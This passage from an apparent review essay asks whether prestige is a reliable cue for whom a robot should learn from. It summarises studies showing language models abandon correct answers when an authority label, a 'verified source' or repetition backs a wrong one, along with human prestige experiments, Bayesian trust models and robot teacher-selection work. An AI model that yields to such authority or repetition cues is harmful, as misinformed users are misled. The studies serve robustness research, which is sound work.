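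Learning from text would help with some of the hard cases from the previous section. Newspapers often mention the notorious criminal, but they also report his conviction, so a model could distinguish his notability from prestige. Articles about the sprinter mostly discuss sprinting. The craftsman in the shed would be even harder to find, since nobody has written about him. Text also rarely covers people's standing within their own families, so a language model's training data may include a lot about famous chefs but nothing about the grandmother.

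### When sources disagree

Schuster and colleagues tested whether 13 openly available models, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, give more weight to some sources than others. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, a model could not choose between the tables from memory.

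The researchers measured how much the model's answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources:

source preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named)

*P*(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. If *P*(A) is 50% without sources and 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because language models often favour an answer for its position.

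Each model ranked the four types of source consistently, and the models' rankings were similar. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

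Follower counts come closest to prestige because they measure how many people have chosen to pay attention to someone. But they don't record why people follow an account, which may be for its expertise, its jokes or its owner's notoriety. A government agency's authority rests on its official role and resources as well as on any respect people have for it.

Repetition could overturn these preferences. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and measured how far the models' answers moved towards the users under different conditions:

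| What the model saw | Average shift towards the users |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

Agreement from a second user should count as further evidence, at least if the two users found the information independently, while showing the same user's table again adds none. Yet the models responded strongly to the repeated table and weakly to the additional person. A robot that behaved like this would misread the ten neighbours' visits to the grandmother. It could also trust a claim more because one talkative relative kept making it.

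Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original rankings. Combining additional training with a prompt about credibility worked better. In one small model, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the original preferences.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the answers showed a stronger preference in the same direction as before, but in 38 the preference reversed. A model's answers about credibility therefore don't reliably predict which source's facts it will use.

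These experiments used English text, many American naming conventions and questions with a fixed set of answers. In real disagreements, some claims are also more plausible than others to begin with, and sources know more about some subjects than others.

### Professors and first-year students

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, looked at expertise within a field. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one in mathematics, one in law and two in medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight more times with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. The hint was either right or wrong, and was attributed to someone at one of four levels of expertise. In medicine, these levels ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

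The clearest results came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, on one of the medical datasets. It answered 54.3% of questions correctly without a hint. Wrong hints had the following effects:

| Who gave the wrong hint | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points |
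| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points |

Wrong hints from the physician cut the model's accuracy to 18.7%, while correct ones raised it to 92.4%. The model also became more confident when the physician's hints were wrong. Only the title had changed, so the difference must come from how the model processes it.

The evidence is weaker in mathematics. Without hints, the models got 18% to 36% of the questions right, which is little better than guessing, so they had few correct answers for a professor to override. For Qwen-2.5-14B, wrong hints raised accuracy from 29.5% to 48.0% when they came from a high-school pupil and to 40.9% when they came from a professor. The professor's hints were still more misleading than the pupil's, but the comparison with no hint is hard to interpret.

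Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which normally work through a problem before answering, are about as susceptible as other models. Their method makes this hard to judge. They measured the probability of each answer letter instead of having the models write a response, so the reasoning models seem to have had no chance to reason.

In a further experiment, the researchers wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per field in different styles, including a professor's and a high-school pupil's, without saying who had written them. They recorded the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and subtracted the average for the pupil's style from the average for the professor's. The result was a direction that roughly represented sounding like an expert. When they removed this direction while a model read a physician's wrong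 hint, the model's accuracy moved back towards its level without hints.

The direction came only from writing style, yet it affected the response to a title. This suggests that the models represent style and titles in partly the same way. That shared representation may also include formality or confidence, which often accompany expertise but aren't the same thing. Someone who writes like a professor could then gain some of a professor's influence without the expertise.

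### A note from a verified source

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models, including three commercial ones, on trivia questions. They took questions that each model had answered correctly and added a single note saying that, according to "the verified source", the answer was something else. Seven of the eight models then switched to the wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of these questions, with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 at the lower end and Grok-4.20 at the upper end. Gemini-3.1-Pro switched on only 0.6%, so this degree of authority bias isn't inevitable in a language model.

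In all five openly available models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a source described as verified changed the most. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert also had less influence than the "verified" source. On a matched set of questions, the source increased Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 points, while the self-described expert increased it by 0.8. Giving the self-described expert less weight is sensible up to a point, because anyone can claim expertise, but anyone can also call a source verified, and the models had no way to check who had verified it.

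Kumar and Chopra then looked for an internal cause. They averaged a model's activations on questions with a wrong note from a source, and subtracted the average on the same questions without one. The result is a "source direction", **v**. They could remove it from any activation **h** by calculating

**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **v**) **v**

If **h** is (3, 4) and **v** is (1, 0), **h′** is (0, 4). The part along **v** is removed, leaving the rest unchanged. They found a "user direction" in the same way, using wrong answers from the supposed expert. The table shows, in percentage points, how removing each direction changed the rate at which models followed wrong answers.

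| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction cut compliance with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, whereas removing the user direction had little effect on it. The effects were less distinct for compliance with users. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced compliance with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel in all three models. Kumar and Chopra offer the interpretation that most of each direction represents the presence of an endorsement and a small remainder represents who gave it.

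The method did not work in every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's assistant persona, used as a control, reduced compliance about as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4, the researchers found no direction that reliably controlled the behaviour. They also chose some settings because these produced the largest effects, which can exaggerate results. However, many of the measurements gave similar figures when repeated on separate questions.

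### What a label can stand for

These experiments are good evidence for part of the first premise. Language models represent labels such as "physician" and "verified source", and these labels change the models' behavior. In some models, researchers can find and remove part of the representation that causes this change.

The experiments do not show that models should trust the labels as much as they do. Following a verified source is often reasonable. Qwen3.5 answered about 75% of the trivia questions correctly without a note. Suppose a real verified source were right 95% of the time, independently of the model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the source would be the right one about 86% of the time, so a model given only these averages should usually switch to the source's answer. Kumar and Chopra counted only cases where switching was a mistake, so their figures can't distinguish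 a gullible model from one that follows a sensible policy but was misled by a dishonest source. They recommend that future tests also measure how well models use correct information. A model would still need evidence of the source's past accuracy to choose a sensible policy.

The prompt also supplied the title, the word "verified" or the number of followers, so the models did not infer anybody's status from how others behaved. A more relevant test would describe a workplace without titles. In one version, colleagues would bring Mara their hardest problems and keep calling her for advice after they had changed jobs. In another, they would fall silent when she came in, and nobody would contact her after leaving. If a model followed Mara's technical advice more often in the first version, it would have used evidence about deference to distinguish respect from fear. The researchers could then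 replace the description with video, to see whether the model still made the distinction when nobody had picked out the relevant events for it.

People already control some robots partly through language. The robot in *LeadVLA* adjusts its distance and formation according to instructions in words. If the kitchen robot used a language model to plan its work, it could respond to status labels as the model does. The grandmother might tell it to fillet the fish from the tail, while a "verified" recipe on a website starts behind the head. Kumar and Chopra did not test agents that act on information they have looked up, so it is unclear how often the robot would follow the website. But the recipe would have a label that models are known to respond to, whereas the robot would have to learn the grandmother's status by watching her family.

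## Whether prestige is a sign of competence

The argument's second premise is that prestige indicates competence. Many of the relevant experiments instead test whether people *treat* prestige as a sign of competence, which they could do even if it never were one. To test this cleanly, experimenters often stage the respect or generate it at random, which breaks any link it might have had with skill. Evidence for the link has to come from groups where respect develops on its own.

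### Children and bystanders

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 children, about four years old on average, a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders stood between the adults and watched only one of them for ten seconds. Further clips showed each adult alone, making different choices. For example, one put coloured balls into a new toy while the other used blocks, or one drank blue water while the other drank yellow. The child then faced the same choice.

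The odds that a child copied an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. If the children had no other reason to favour either adult, this means they copied the watched one about 61% of the time. The effect depended on the kind of choice:

| Choice | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All choices together | 2.37 | 1.22 to 4.58 |
| How to use a new toy | 8.25 | 1.15 to 59.00 |
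| What to eat and drink | 4.09 | 1.02 to 16.38 |
| Which object to call a "stroop" | 0.57 | not significant |

With so few children, the intervals are very wide. The true effect for toys could be slight or enormous.

In a second experiment, 48 children saw three bystanders watch one of two women, either while she used objects such as crayons or while she ate and drank. The children followed her about 69% of the time when the later choice was of the same kind, but only 52% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, when it was of the other kind. They seem to have kept track of what the attention was for, and a robot would need to label its graph of deference with the same information. Yet when asked who had received the attention, only 22 of the 48 named one of the women, and only 12 of those named the right one.

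A later and larger study, *Unselective Overimitators* (Chudek, Baron and Birch, 2016), found no such selectivity, but it tested a different behaviour, the copying of useless actions. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, children aged two to seven watched two women try to get stickers out of a puzzle box. In one condition, onlookers watched one woman and ignored the other. In another, one woman said she had obtained five stickers and the other said she had obtained none. In both conditions, the children were equally likely to copy either woman's useless actions. Because they ignored success as well as prestige, the result doesn't count against prestige in particular.

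An earlier experiment by McGuigan, *The influence of model status on the tendency of young children*, found that five-year-olds copied useless actions most often from high-status adults. But those adults were the children's head teacher and class teacher, and the children copied only the head teacher reliably more often than the low-status adults. A child might copy a head teacher out of fear, just as staff might fall silent around an intimidating boss.

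### Random attention in an arrowhead game

In *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) tested whether adults prefer success cues to prestige cues when they have both. They asked 113 American students to design a virtual arrowhead and use it in three seasons of 30 hunts. Each hunt earned up to 1,000 calories, depending on how close the design was to a hidden best one. Between hunts, students could experiment with their own design, which lost them 167 calories, or copy one of five other arrowheads without losing any.

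A student who considered copying an arrowhead saw how many seconds each of four other players had supposedly spent looking at it. The players were invented, and a computer picked each time at random between 0 and 20 seconds, so the times contained no information about which arrowhead was best. The researchers excluded the 27% of students who did not believe the players were real.

In the first two seasons, each extra second of attention raised the odds that a student would choose an arrowhead by between 2% and 5%. The effect was statistically significant for two of the four arrowheads that the researchers compared with the fifth. At those rates, ten extra seconds would raise the odds by roughly 24% to 60%.

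In the third season, students could also see recent hunting scores, which did contain useful information. If people use prestige only as a substitute for success, they should have switched to the scores. Instead, viewing times and scores predicted their choices about equally well. On a measure of fit where lower is better, a model based on viewing times had a value of 1,424.7, and one based on hunting success had a value of 1,425.9.

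Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the students may have learned to rely on viewing times in the first two seasons, when they had no scores to use. The comparison also doesn't show that the students relied heavily on either cue. Still, this is a problem for the theory, because students who could see real results kept responding to a computer-generated audience.

### Prestige that emerges in a group

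In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (2020), Brand, Heap and colleagues let prestige arise from people's own choices. They recruited 269 people for an online quiz in 30 groups of up to ten. The 100 questions covered geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects, and each had two possible answers. Players could answer a question themselves or copy another player's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions.

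For the last 60 questions, anyone who wanted to copy first had to choose between two kinds of information about the other players. The choices differed between conditions:

| Condition | What copiers saw at first | What they could choose later | Preference for copying counts (89% interval) | Later copying rate | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random ID numbers | ID numbers or copying counts | 1.57 (−0.22 to 3.45) | 9% | 66.9% |
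| Prestige | Scores | ID numbers or copying counts | 3.15 (1.32 to 5.09) | 13.5% | 69.7% |
| Success | Scores | Scores or copying counts | −3.62 (−5.47 to −1.81) | 15% | 69.5% |

A preference of 0 means players chose the two kinds of information equally often, and a negative number means they preferred the alternative to copying counts. Players clearly preferred the counts when the counts reflected earlier scores and the scores were unavailable. When they could see scores, they used those instead. The theory predicts this pattern, which contradicts the arrowhead result. The control condition is less clear, because the estimate leans towards the counts even though they were meaningless there.

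The quiz also provides direct evidence for the second premise. In the conditions where players could see scores, those who did better on the quiz attracted more copiers. In 16 of those 20 groups, one player was copied more than ten times, compared with only two of the ten control groups. By chance, the three best players in the experiment were all in control groups, where nobody could see their scores. Each scored over 90%, yet the others copied them only two, three and five times.

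Morgan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment that varied how much participants could learn directly about one another's performance. Prestige was a reliable sign of skill in every condition except the one with the poorest information, where the relationship was much weaker and several people with little skill gained considerable prestige.

### Villages and clubs

Results from outside the laboratory are less consistent. For example, Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study in which researchers asked Tsimane villagers in the Bolivian Amazon to list the important men and say why they mattered. Villagers cited formal positions in 72% of the nominations and knowledge in only 2.5%. Men who knew more about medicinal plants did not have more prestige.

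Another team found that good Tsimane hunters did receive more respect. But schooling and fluent Spanish, not hunting skill, gave a man more influence over disputes at village meetings. According to the review, this may be because people go on respecting skills that used to be more important. If so, prestige can be an accurate sign of competence at something the learner no longer needs.

The best evidence that prestige is a sign of competence comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Researchers asked people to rank hunters from photographs, then tested the hunters. Those with better reputations tended to have better aim, pull heavier bows and know more about animal calls, but they did not tend to have sharper eyesight. Studies in Fiji also linked prestige to knowledge, but they measured knowledge by asking villagers who knew most. People naturally respect those they believe to be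 knowledgeable, so this link doesn't show that the belief is correct. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is difficult to say convincingly whether prestige and skill generally go together.

They think following prestigious people outside their field is safer in a small community, where the same people are often good at many things, than in the digital era, when a foreign pop singer may influence young people more than skilled adults nearby do.

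In *Trusting the experts*, Brand and colleagues gave 397 people a similar quiz and measured how far competence carried over between fields. Early art scores had a correlation of 0.71 with later art scores, but early scores for guessing weights had a correlation of only 0.38 with later art scores. Players most wanted to see how often others had been copied on the same topic, then how often they had been copied overall, then how often on a different topic, with a random ID number last.

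The players' preference was not always the best policy. Overall scores predicted later geography scores better (0.59) than early geography scores did (0.47), possibly because the overall scores came from 60 questions and the geography scores from only 15. A robot might do better to follow someone with a long general record than someone with a short record in the relevant subject.

A person's general standing can also be unrelated to their competence. In volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs, members' prestige was related to whether they held a position such as captain or secretary, but not to their scores in a general quiz. However, when the groups had to nominate someone to complete a bonus round, they chose the person with the best score rather than the most prestigious one.

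### How an early lead persists

Prestige can become separated from skill because learners pay attention to whoever already has attention. In Nakata and colleagues' simulation, this alone produced very large differences in prestige, even though no behaviour was better than another. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) found a milder version among AI agents that chose which scientific papers to visit. When agents could see one another's choices, a lead of ten percentage points in the first ten visits was associated with a lead of 3.09 points in the next ninety, compared with 0.19 points when agents chose independently.

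These figures control for each paper's general appeal, but they are correlations. The study also found that social information mostly concentrated attention on papers the agents already favoured. So an early lead can bring a paper extra attention, but popularity still partly reflects what the agents favoured.

Copying successful people instead of prestigious ones does not entirely avoid the problem. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulated a community of scientists and found that the agents overestimated how good their theories were, whatever strategy they used to learn from one another. When a community cannot measure quality accurately, a theory's apparent success may be misleading, and its author's prestige is an even less direct sign of quality.

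### Skinner's model of repeated evaluation

Prestige can also reinforce itself when judges are rational and never look at one another's opinions. *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias* (Skinner, 2019) shows how this could happen when judges evaluate the same people repeatedly.

1. Each candidate has a fixed ability. Abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
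2. All candidates take an exam. A candidate's score *s* is their ability plus a random error with standard deviation *w*, so a larger *w* means a less precise exam.
3. The judges admit the top 5% to a prestige class.
4. The candidates take another exam. The judges combine each candidate's new score with what they expect from someone in that class, then admit the 5% with the highest estimated abilities.
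5. The judges repeat step 4 many times.

In step 4, they use Bayes' rule:

estimated ability = (μ*w*² + *s*σ²) / (*w*² + σ²)

Here μ is the average ability the judges expect in the candidate's class, and σ² is the variance they expect, which measures how much its members' abilities differ. Suppose the classes were perfectly chosen and *w* is 0.3. Two candidates each score 1.7, but only one belongs to the prestige class. The judges would estimate the member's ability at about 1.84 and the outsider's at about 1.52. Adjusting imperfect exam scores in this way is correct if the judges' expectations are accurate.

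The long-term result depends on where those expectations come from. If the judges get to know members of both classes after each round, they can base their expectations on people's true abilities. Members of the prestige class then keep an advantage, but outsiders can still replace them.

Judges go wrong if they base their expectations on their own previous estimates. The formula pulls every score towards the class average, so the estimates vary less than people's real abilities do. Judges who treat these estimates as true abilities will conclude that members of a class are more alike than they are. In the next round, they will give the exam less weight and pull the scores even closer to the average.

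For a class whose true variance is 1, Skinner's simplified equation for this process is

new σ² = σ⁴(1 + *w*²) / (σ² + *w*²)²

The exam's weight in each estimate is σ² / (σ² + *w*²). If the judges start with the correct variance, this weight changes as follows:

| Round | Weight of the exam when *w* = 0.5 | Weight of the exam when *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% |
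| 5 | 73% | 37% |
| 7 | 73% | 20% |
| 9 | 72% | 4% |

The weight settles at about 72% with the more precise exam but falls towards zero with the less precise one, and the judges end up treating everyone in a class as identical.

The change between these outcomes is a sudden jump, which physicists call a first-order transition. Below a threshold of *w* = 1/√3, or about 0.577, σ² can settle at a value that stays the same from one round to the next. That value falls as *w* rises, reaching a third of the true variance at the threshold, where the exam's weight is 50%. Beyond the threshold, no such value exists, and the exam's weight eventually drops to zero.

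Members of the prestige class differ less from one another, so their threshold is much lower, about 0.215. Between the two thresholds, an outsider can still enter the prestige class with an exceptional score, but this becomes extremely rare. Above 0.577, nobody moves between the classes. Skinner's simulations of large groups of candidates showed the same collapse.

Few real exams could meet the lower threshold, because an exam with an error of 0.215 would have a correlation of about 0.98 with true ability. But the collapse happens only if the judges learn nothing new about people between exams. Skinner notes that the exam would keep some weight if accurate knowledge of the class contributed steadily to the judges' expectations, even by a small amount.

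Skinner also tells readers to be wary when a physicist proposes a new "simple model". This one assumes that ability never changes and that exams have no systematic bias. A conference experiment that Skinner cites provides evidence that prestige affects real evaluations. Two committees reviewed papers, and the one that could see authors' names and institutions was between 1.6 and 2.1 times as likely to accept papers from famous authors or prestigious institutions.

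The kitchen robot should keep its evidence separate from its conclusions. If it rates the grandmother highly after one good dinner, it should not treat that rating as new evidence when it judges the next dinner.

### Manufactured prestige

People can also fake prestige. Atkisson and colleagues had a computer invent an audience for each arrowhead, and the students were more likely to copy arrowheads with larger audiences. Chudek and colleagues influenced children with only a few bystanders and ten seconds of staged attention. People who buy social media followers also fake prestige, and a robot that relied on follower counts could not tell bought followers from real ones.

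A prestigious person can also draw attention to someone else. Niitsuma, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers*, analysed more than 55 million posts and 520 million reposts on Twitter. Users with high influence scores were better at spreading content that other people had written. A post's popularity may therefore reflect the standing of the person who shared it rather than anything about its author.

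Borrowed prestige can do harm. Jiménez and Mesoudi report an exploratory finding that anti-vaccination messages influenced people's decisions especially strongly when they came from doctors. But borrowed prestige doesn't always influence people. In another study they describe, attributing quotations to someone famous, such as Van Gogh, didn't make people like them more than attributing them to an invented person. Readers could judge for themselves whether they liked a quotation, so they had little reason to care who had said it.

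Prestige can sway experts too. Art experts liked portraits more when researchers told them the portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, but the label had little effect on other people. The experts presumably cared more about what the museum's choice implied.

### When a weak sign is good enough

A defender of prestige can accept all these problems, because a learner who would otherwise choose a teacher at random only needs prestige to do better than chance, as long as better information takes too much effort to get. Suppose a good teacher is worth 10 points to a learner. A random choice finds one 50% of the time, following prestige finds one 65% of the time, and testing every candidate finds one 80% of the time but takes effort equivalent to losing 2 points. The expected gains are 5, 6.5 and 6, so the learner should follow prestige. If the effort of testing is equivalent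 to losing only 1 point, testing gains 7 and becomes the best choice.

*Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, explains why prestige might be a better guide to competence than a learner's own quick impression, because it can reflect an average over many performances that other people have seen. If 25 people form independent impressions, the typical error in their average is a fifth of one person's. If they influence one another enough for their errors to have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the error by only about 28%, and even a much larger crowd would reduce it by no more than about 29%.

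Even the frozen prestige class in Skinner's model could be useful to a newcomer. When *w* is 0.7, the people admitted after the first exam have an average ability about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A learner who picked one of them at random would usually get a good teacher, although some better teachers would remain permanently outside the class. Abilities are fixed in the model, and this advantage could disappear if they changed.

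Some experiments support the defence. In a pilot study in Finland, Brand and colleagues asked people to guess a hidden pattern. Participants used prestige least when they could see others' success for free. When that information was costly, they used prestige as much as when prestige was the only information they had. The later quiz in *Trusting the experts* suggests that relevant prestige may also improve results. Players who could choose between seeing overall popularity and popularity on a particular topic averaged 27.4 correct answers out of 40 in the second round. Those who could see only popularity on another topic or a random number averaged 24.8. However, the researchers tested the second group separately, and in the 2020 quiz the prestige condition's small advantage over the control was not reliable.

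Morgan and colleagues suggest that prestige is most useful when learners have a moderate amount of direct information about performance. Knowing whom others admire adds little if learners can see exactly how well everyone performs, and the wrong people may become prestigious if nobody can see much. The neighbours' admiration for the grandmother is therefore most useful to the robot when they have eaten her fish many times and the robot has never seen her cook.

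## Robots that learn from results which teacher to trust

Once the robot has followed the grandmother's advice a few times, it can compare what she told it with what happened and keep a record, so it no longer depends on her neighbours' opinion of her. Researchers have built robots and simulated learners that use such records to choose teachers, without knowing who admires whom. These systems bear on the third premise, that a machine can learn something from prestige that it could not as easily estimate directly, because they show how hard direct estimation is.

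### Counting good and bad advice

The simplest record is a count of how often a person's advice has been right and wrong. The plain share of right answers is misleading when the count is small, since someone who has answered a single question correctly would score 100%. A common remedy is to begin with a few imaginary answers and add the real ones to them. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta prior and write it Beta(*a*, *b*). The estimate is then

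estimated accuracy = (*a* + right answers) / (*a* + *b* + all answers)

A robot that knows nothing about a person can start with Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Suppose the father has been right 8 times out of 10 and a visiting aunt 2 times out of 2. The robot would estimate his accuracy as 9/12 and hers as 3/4, which are both 0.75, but it should be more certain about the father. The chance that he is wrong more often than right is about 3%, compared with 12.5% for the aunt. He is therefore the safer person to ask if guests are on their way, but on a quiet evening, when a mistake matters less, the robot would learn more by asking the aunt because it is less sure how accurate she is.

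The robot could use prestige to set the prior. It might start at Beta(4, 1) for anyone whose cooking the neighbours admire, which gives an initial estimate of 0.8, as if it had started at Beta(1, 1) and seen the person be right three times out of three. If an admired cook then gives only bad advice, the robot's estimate for her falls below 0.5 at the fourth error, while its estimate for a stranger who starts at Beta(1, 1) falls below 0.5 at the first.

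A robot that was far more impressed by prestige could start at Beta(40, 10), which also gives 0.8:

| Record so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 1) | Beta(40, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice yet | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 wrong | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 wrong | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 8 right out of 20 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 40 right out of 100 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

After 100 pieces of advice from someone who is right 40% of the time, Beta(4, 1) gives almost the same estimate as Beta(1, 1), so her prestige barely matters any more. With Beta(40, 10), the robot still estimates that she is right more than half the time. Even if she were wrong every time from the start, it would take 31 errors to bring that estimate below 0.5. The programmer has to choose both what accuracy prestige suggests and how many observations it is worth. The robot could learn both from experience. If it had worked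 in other kitchens and found that nearly every admired cook was right about 80% of the time, a strong prior would make sense. If some were right 95% of the time and others 50%, it should use a weak one.

The robot could count the same evidence twice. Suppose the neighbours admire the grandmother because of ten Friday dinners, and the robot was in the kitchen for all ten. If it sets its prior for her at Beta(4, 1) because of their admiration and then adds the ten dinners to her record, those dinners raise its estimate of her twice. Prestige should affect the prior only insofar as it comes from meals the robot did not see.

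Evidence also corrects a prior that overrates someone more reliably than one that underrates someone. If the robot always asks the person with the highest estimate, it will soon discover that an admired cook is bad, because it will follow her advice. But suppose the grandmother is right 70% of the time, and the family has a shy lodger whom nobody admires but who is right 95% of the time. The robot's estimate for the lodger starts at 0.5, and its estimate for the grandmother will probably settle near 0.7, so it will never ask the lodger anything. It can discover that the lodger is good only if it sometimes asks someone who doesn't look like the best choice.

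### An arm with three teachers

One way to do that is to choose at random now and then. In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018) tested an algorithm that sometimes chooses at random, called SGIM-ACTS ("Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy"), on a simulated robot arm with a single joint. The arm had to learn to throw a ball to a chosen distance and height with a wall in the way, and to place the ball at a chosen angle, which required it to nearly stop before letting go. Fourteen numbers described each movement, seven for accelerations and seven for how long each one lasted.

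The arm could practise alone or learn from one of three simulated teachers, by either mimicry or emulation. In mimicry, it copied the teacher's movement with small variations. In emulation, it ignored the movement, took the teacher's result as its goal and looked for its own way to reach it. The arm therefore had seven strategies, which were mimicking or emulating each of the three teachers and practising alone.

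The algorithm doesn't estimate how good a teacher is. It measures how much the arm improves. Before each practice session, it records how close the arm can get to a goal, and afterwards it measures this again. Progress is the improvement per movement tried, after some rescaling. The algorithm then calculates

interest(*R*, σ) = average recent progress on goals in *R* using strategy σ / κ(σ)

Here *R* is a group of similar goals, such as throws of roughly the same distance and height, and κ(σ) is the cost of the strategy. Nguyen and Oudeyer set the cost at 2 for every strategy that involved a teacher and 1 for practising alone. A strategy with a teacher therefore had a higher interest value only if it brought more than twice as much progress as practising alone. If recent progress averaged 0.3 with a teacher and 0.2 alone, the interest values would be 0.15 and 0.2, and the arm would usually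 practise alone.

In 95% of sessions, the arm chose a group of goals and a strategy with a probability that rose with their interest. In the other 5% it chose at random, so even a teacher who had seemed useless could be tried again. After more than ten attempts in a group with one strategy, the algorithm split the group in two, separating goals where the strategy had different levels of interest. Throwing and placing were separate from the start, but the algorithm could divide them further. Earlier sections suggested that a robot should label each person's prestige by subject, and SGIM-ACTS can find some of the boundaries between subjects from the results.

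Teacher 1 had learned to throw through the same kind of solitary practice that the robot arm could do. Teacher 2 was an expert at placing. Teacher 3 was just as expert at placing, but the robot read the last two accelerations in each of its demonstrations as their opposites, so when teacher 3 braked at the end of a movement, the robot's copy would speed up.

Nguyen and Oudeyer let the arm make 8,000 movements and tested it after every 1,000 on a separate set of goals. Averaged over the two skills, SGIM-ACTS ended with smaller errors than random movement, solitary practice, or mimicking or emulating any single teacher throughout. Its choices also made sense:

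- It seldom asked teacher 1 for help with placing.
- It seldom mimicked teacher 3, but it emulated teachers 2 and 3 about equally often.
- It made little use of teacher 1 even for throwing, because it learned to throw quickly by itself.
- It practised alone more and more as its skill grew.

Teacher 3's results were as good as teacher 2's, so admirers would presumably have given the two equal prestige. But teacher 3's movements were nearly useless to this learner, though the results still served as goals. Roboticists call this a correspondence problem, meaning that the learner cannot correctly map the teacher's body or actions onto its own.

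A robot that relies on prestige is likely to miss such problems, because the people who defer to a teacher have human bodies. Suppose the grandmother's method depends on feeling for the bones with her fingertips. Her neighbours admire the method because it works for them. A robot with a metal gripper and no sense of touch might ruin every fish by copying her hands, even if her reputation for skill were perfectly accurate. It could instead study her finished fillets and find its own way to make them.

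Learning progress can also fall while prestige stays high. A teacher can remain the best in the village long after a particular learner has absorbed everything she has to teach. The arm would then stop consulting her because it would no longer be improving, while a robot that followed prestige would keep returning to her.

The experiment was an easy test in some respects. The teachers were programs whose skill never varied, the costs were arbitrary, and the arm could practise thousands of times because the balls were simulated. Nguyen and Oudeyer call for tests with physical robots and everyday users. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, reviews later work that extends the approach to tasks made up of simpler ones, where the learner asks the best tutor for help with each part. She reports that learners who choose when and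 whom to ask learn faster from fewer demonstrations and suffer less from poor teaching.

### Helpers and tricksters

If the arm makes no progress with a teacher, SGIM-ACTS will rank that teacher low, whether the cause is incompetence, dishonesty or movements that are hard to copy. The reason may not matter for choosing tonight's teacher, but it matters for predicting what the person will do next. A father who misremembers a recipe will be right again once he checks the book, but a brother who enjoys watching the robot fail will still mislead it after checking.

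Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, gave a robot a way to represent the difference. They extended a model that two of them had designed in 2016 and installed it in Pepper, a humanoid robot. To test it, they borrowed an experiment from the psychologists Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011). In the original, 90 children aged three to five watched a video of one adult advising another about which of two boxes contained a sticker. The adviser was either a "helper", who always pointed to the right box, or a "tricker", who always pointed to the wrong one. The same adviser then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished between helpers and trickers.

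For the robot, the researchers replaced the boxes with two marked places on a table. The adviser put a sticker on one of them and told the robot where to look. During the first six rounds, the robot always followed the advice, looked for the sticker with its camera and stored the result. After that, it had to decide whether to follow the adviser or look in the other place.

The robot recognised each adviser by face and built a small Bayesian network for each one. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, in which arrows show which facts influence which others. The four facts here were where the adviser believed the sticker was, where the adviser pointed, where the robot believed the sticker was, and where the robot searched. The adviser's belief influenced where they pointed, and the robot's search depended on its own belief and on where the adviser pointed. Every network had the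 same arrows, but its probabilities came from the robot's experience with that adviser.

The researchers tested two versions, which differed in how the robot stored a piece of wrong advice. The "mature" version recorded that the adviser had pointed to one place while believing that the sticker was in the other. The "immature" version recorded that the adviser had believed the wrong advice. The results were as follows:

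| Version of the robot | Adviser | Probability of searching where the adviser pointed | Probability it gave to the adviser pointing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
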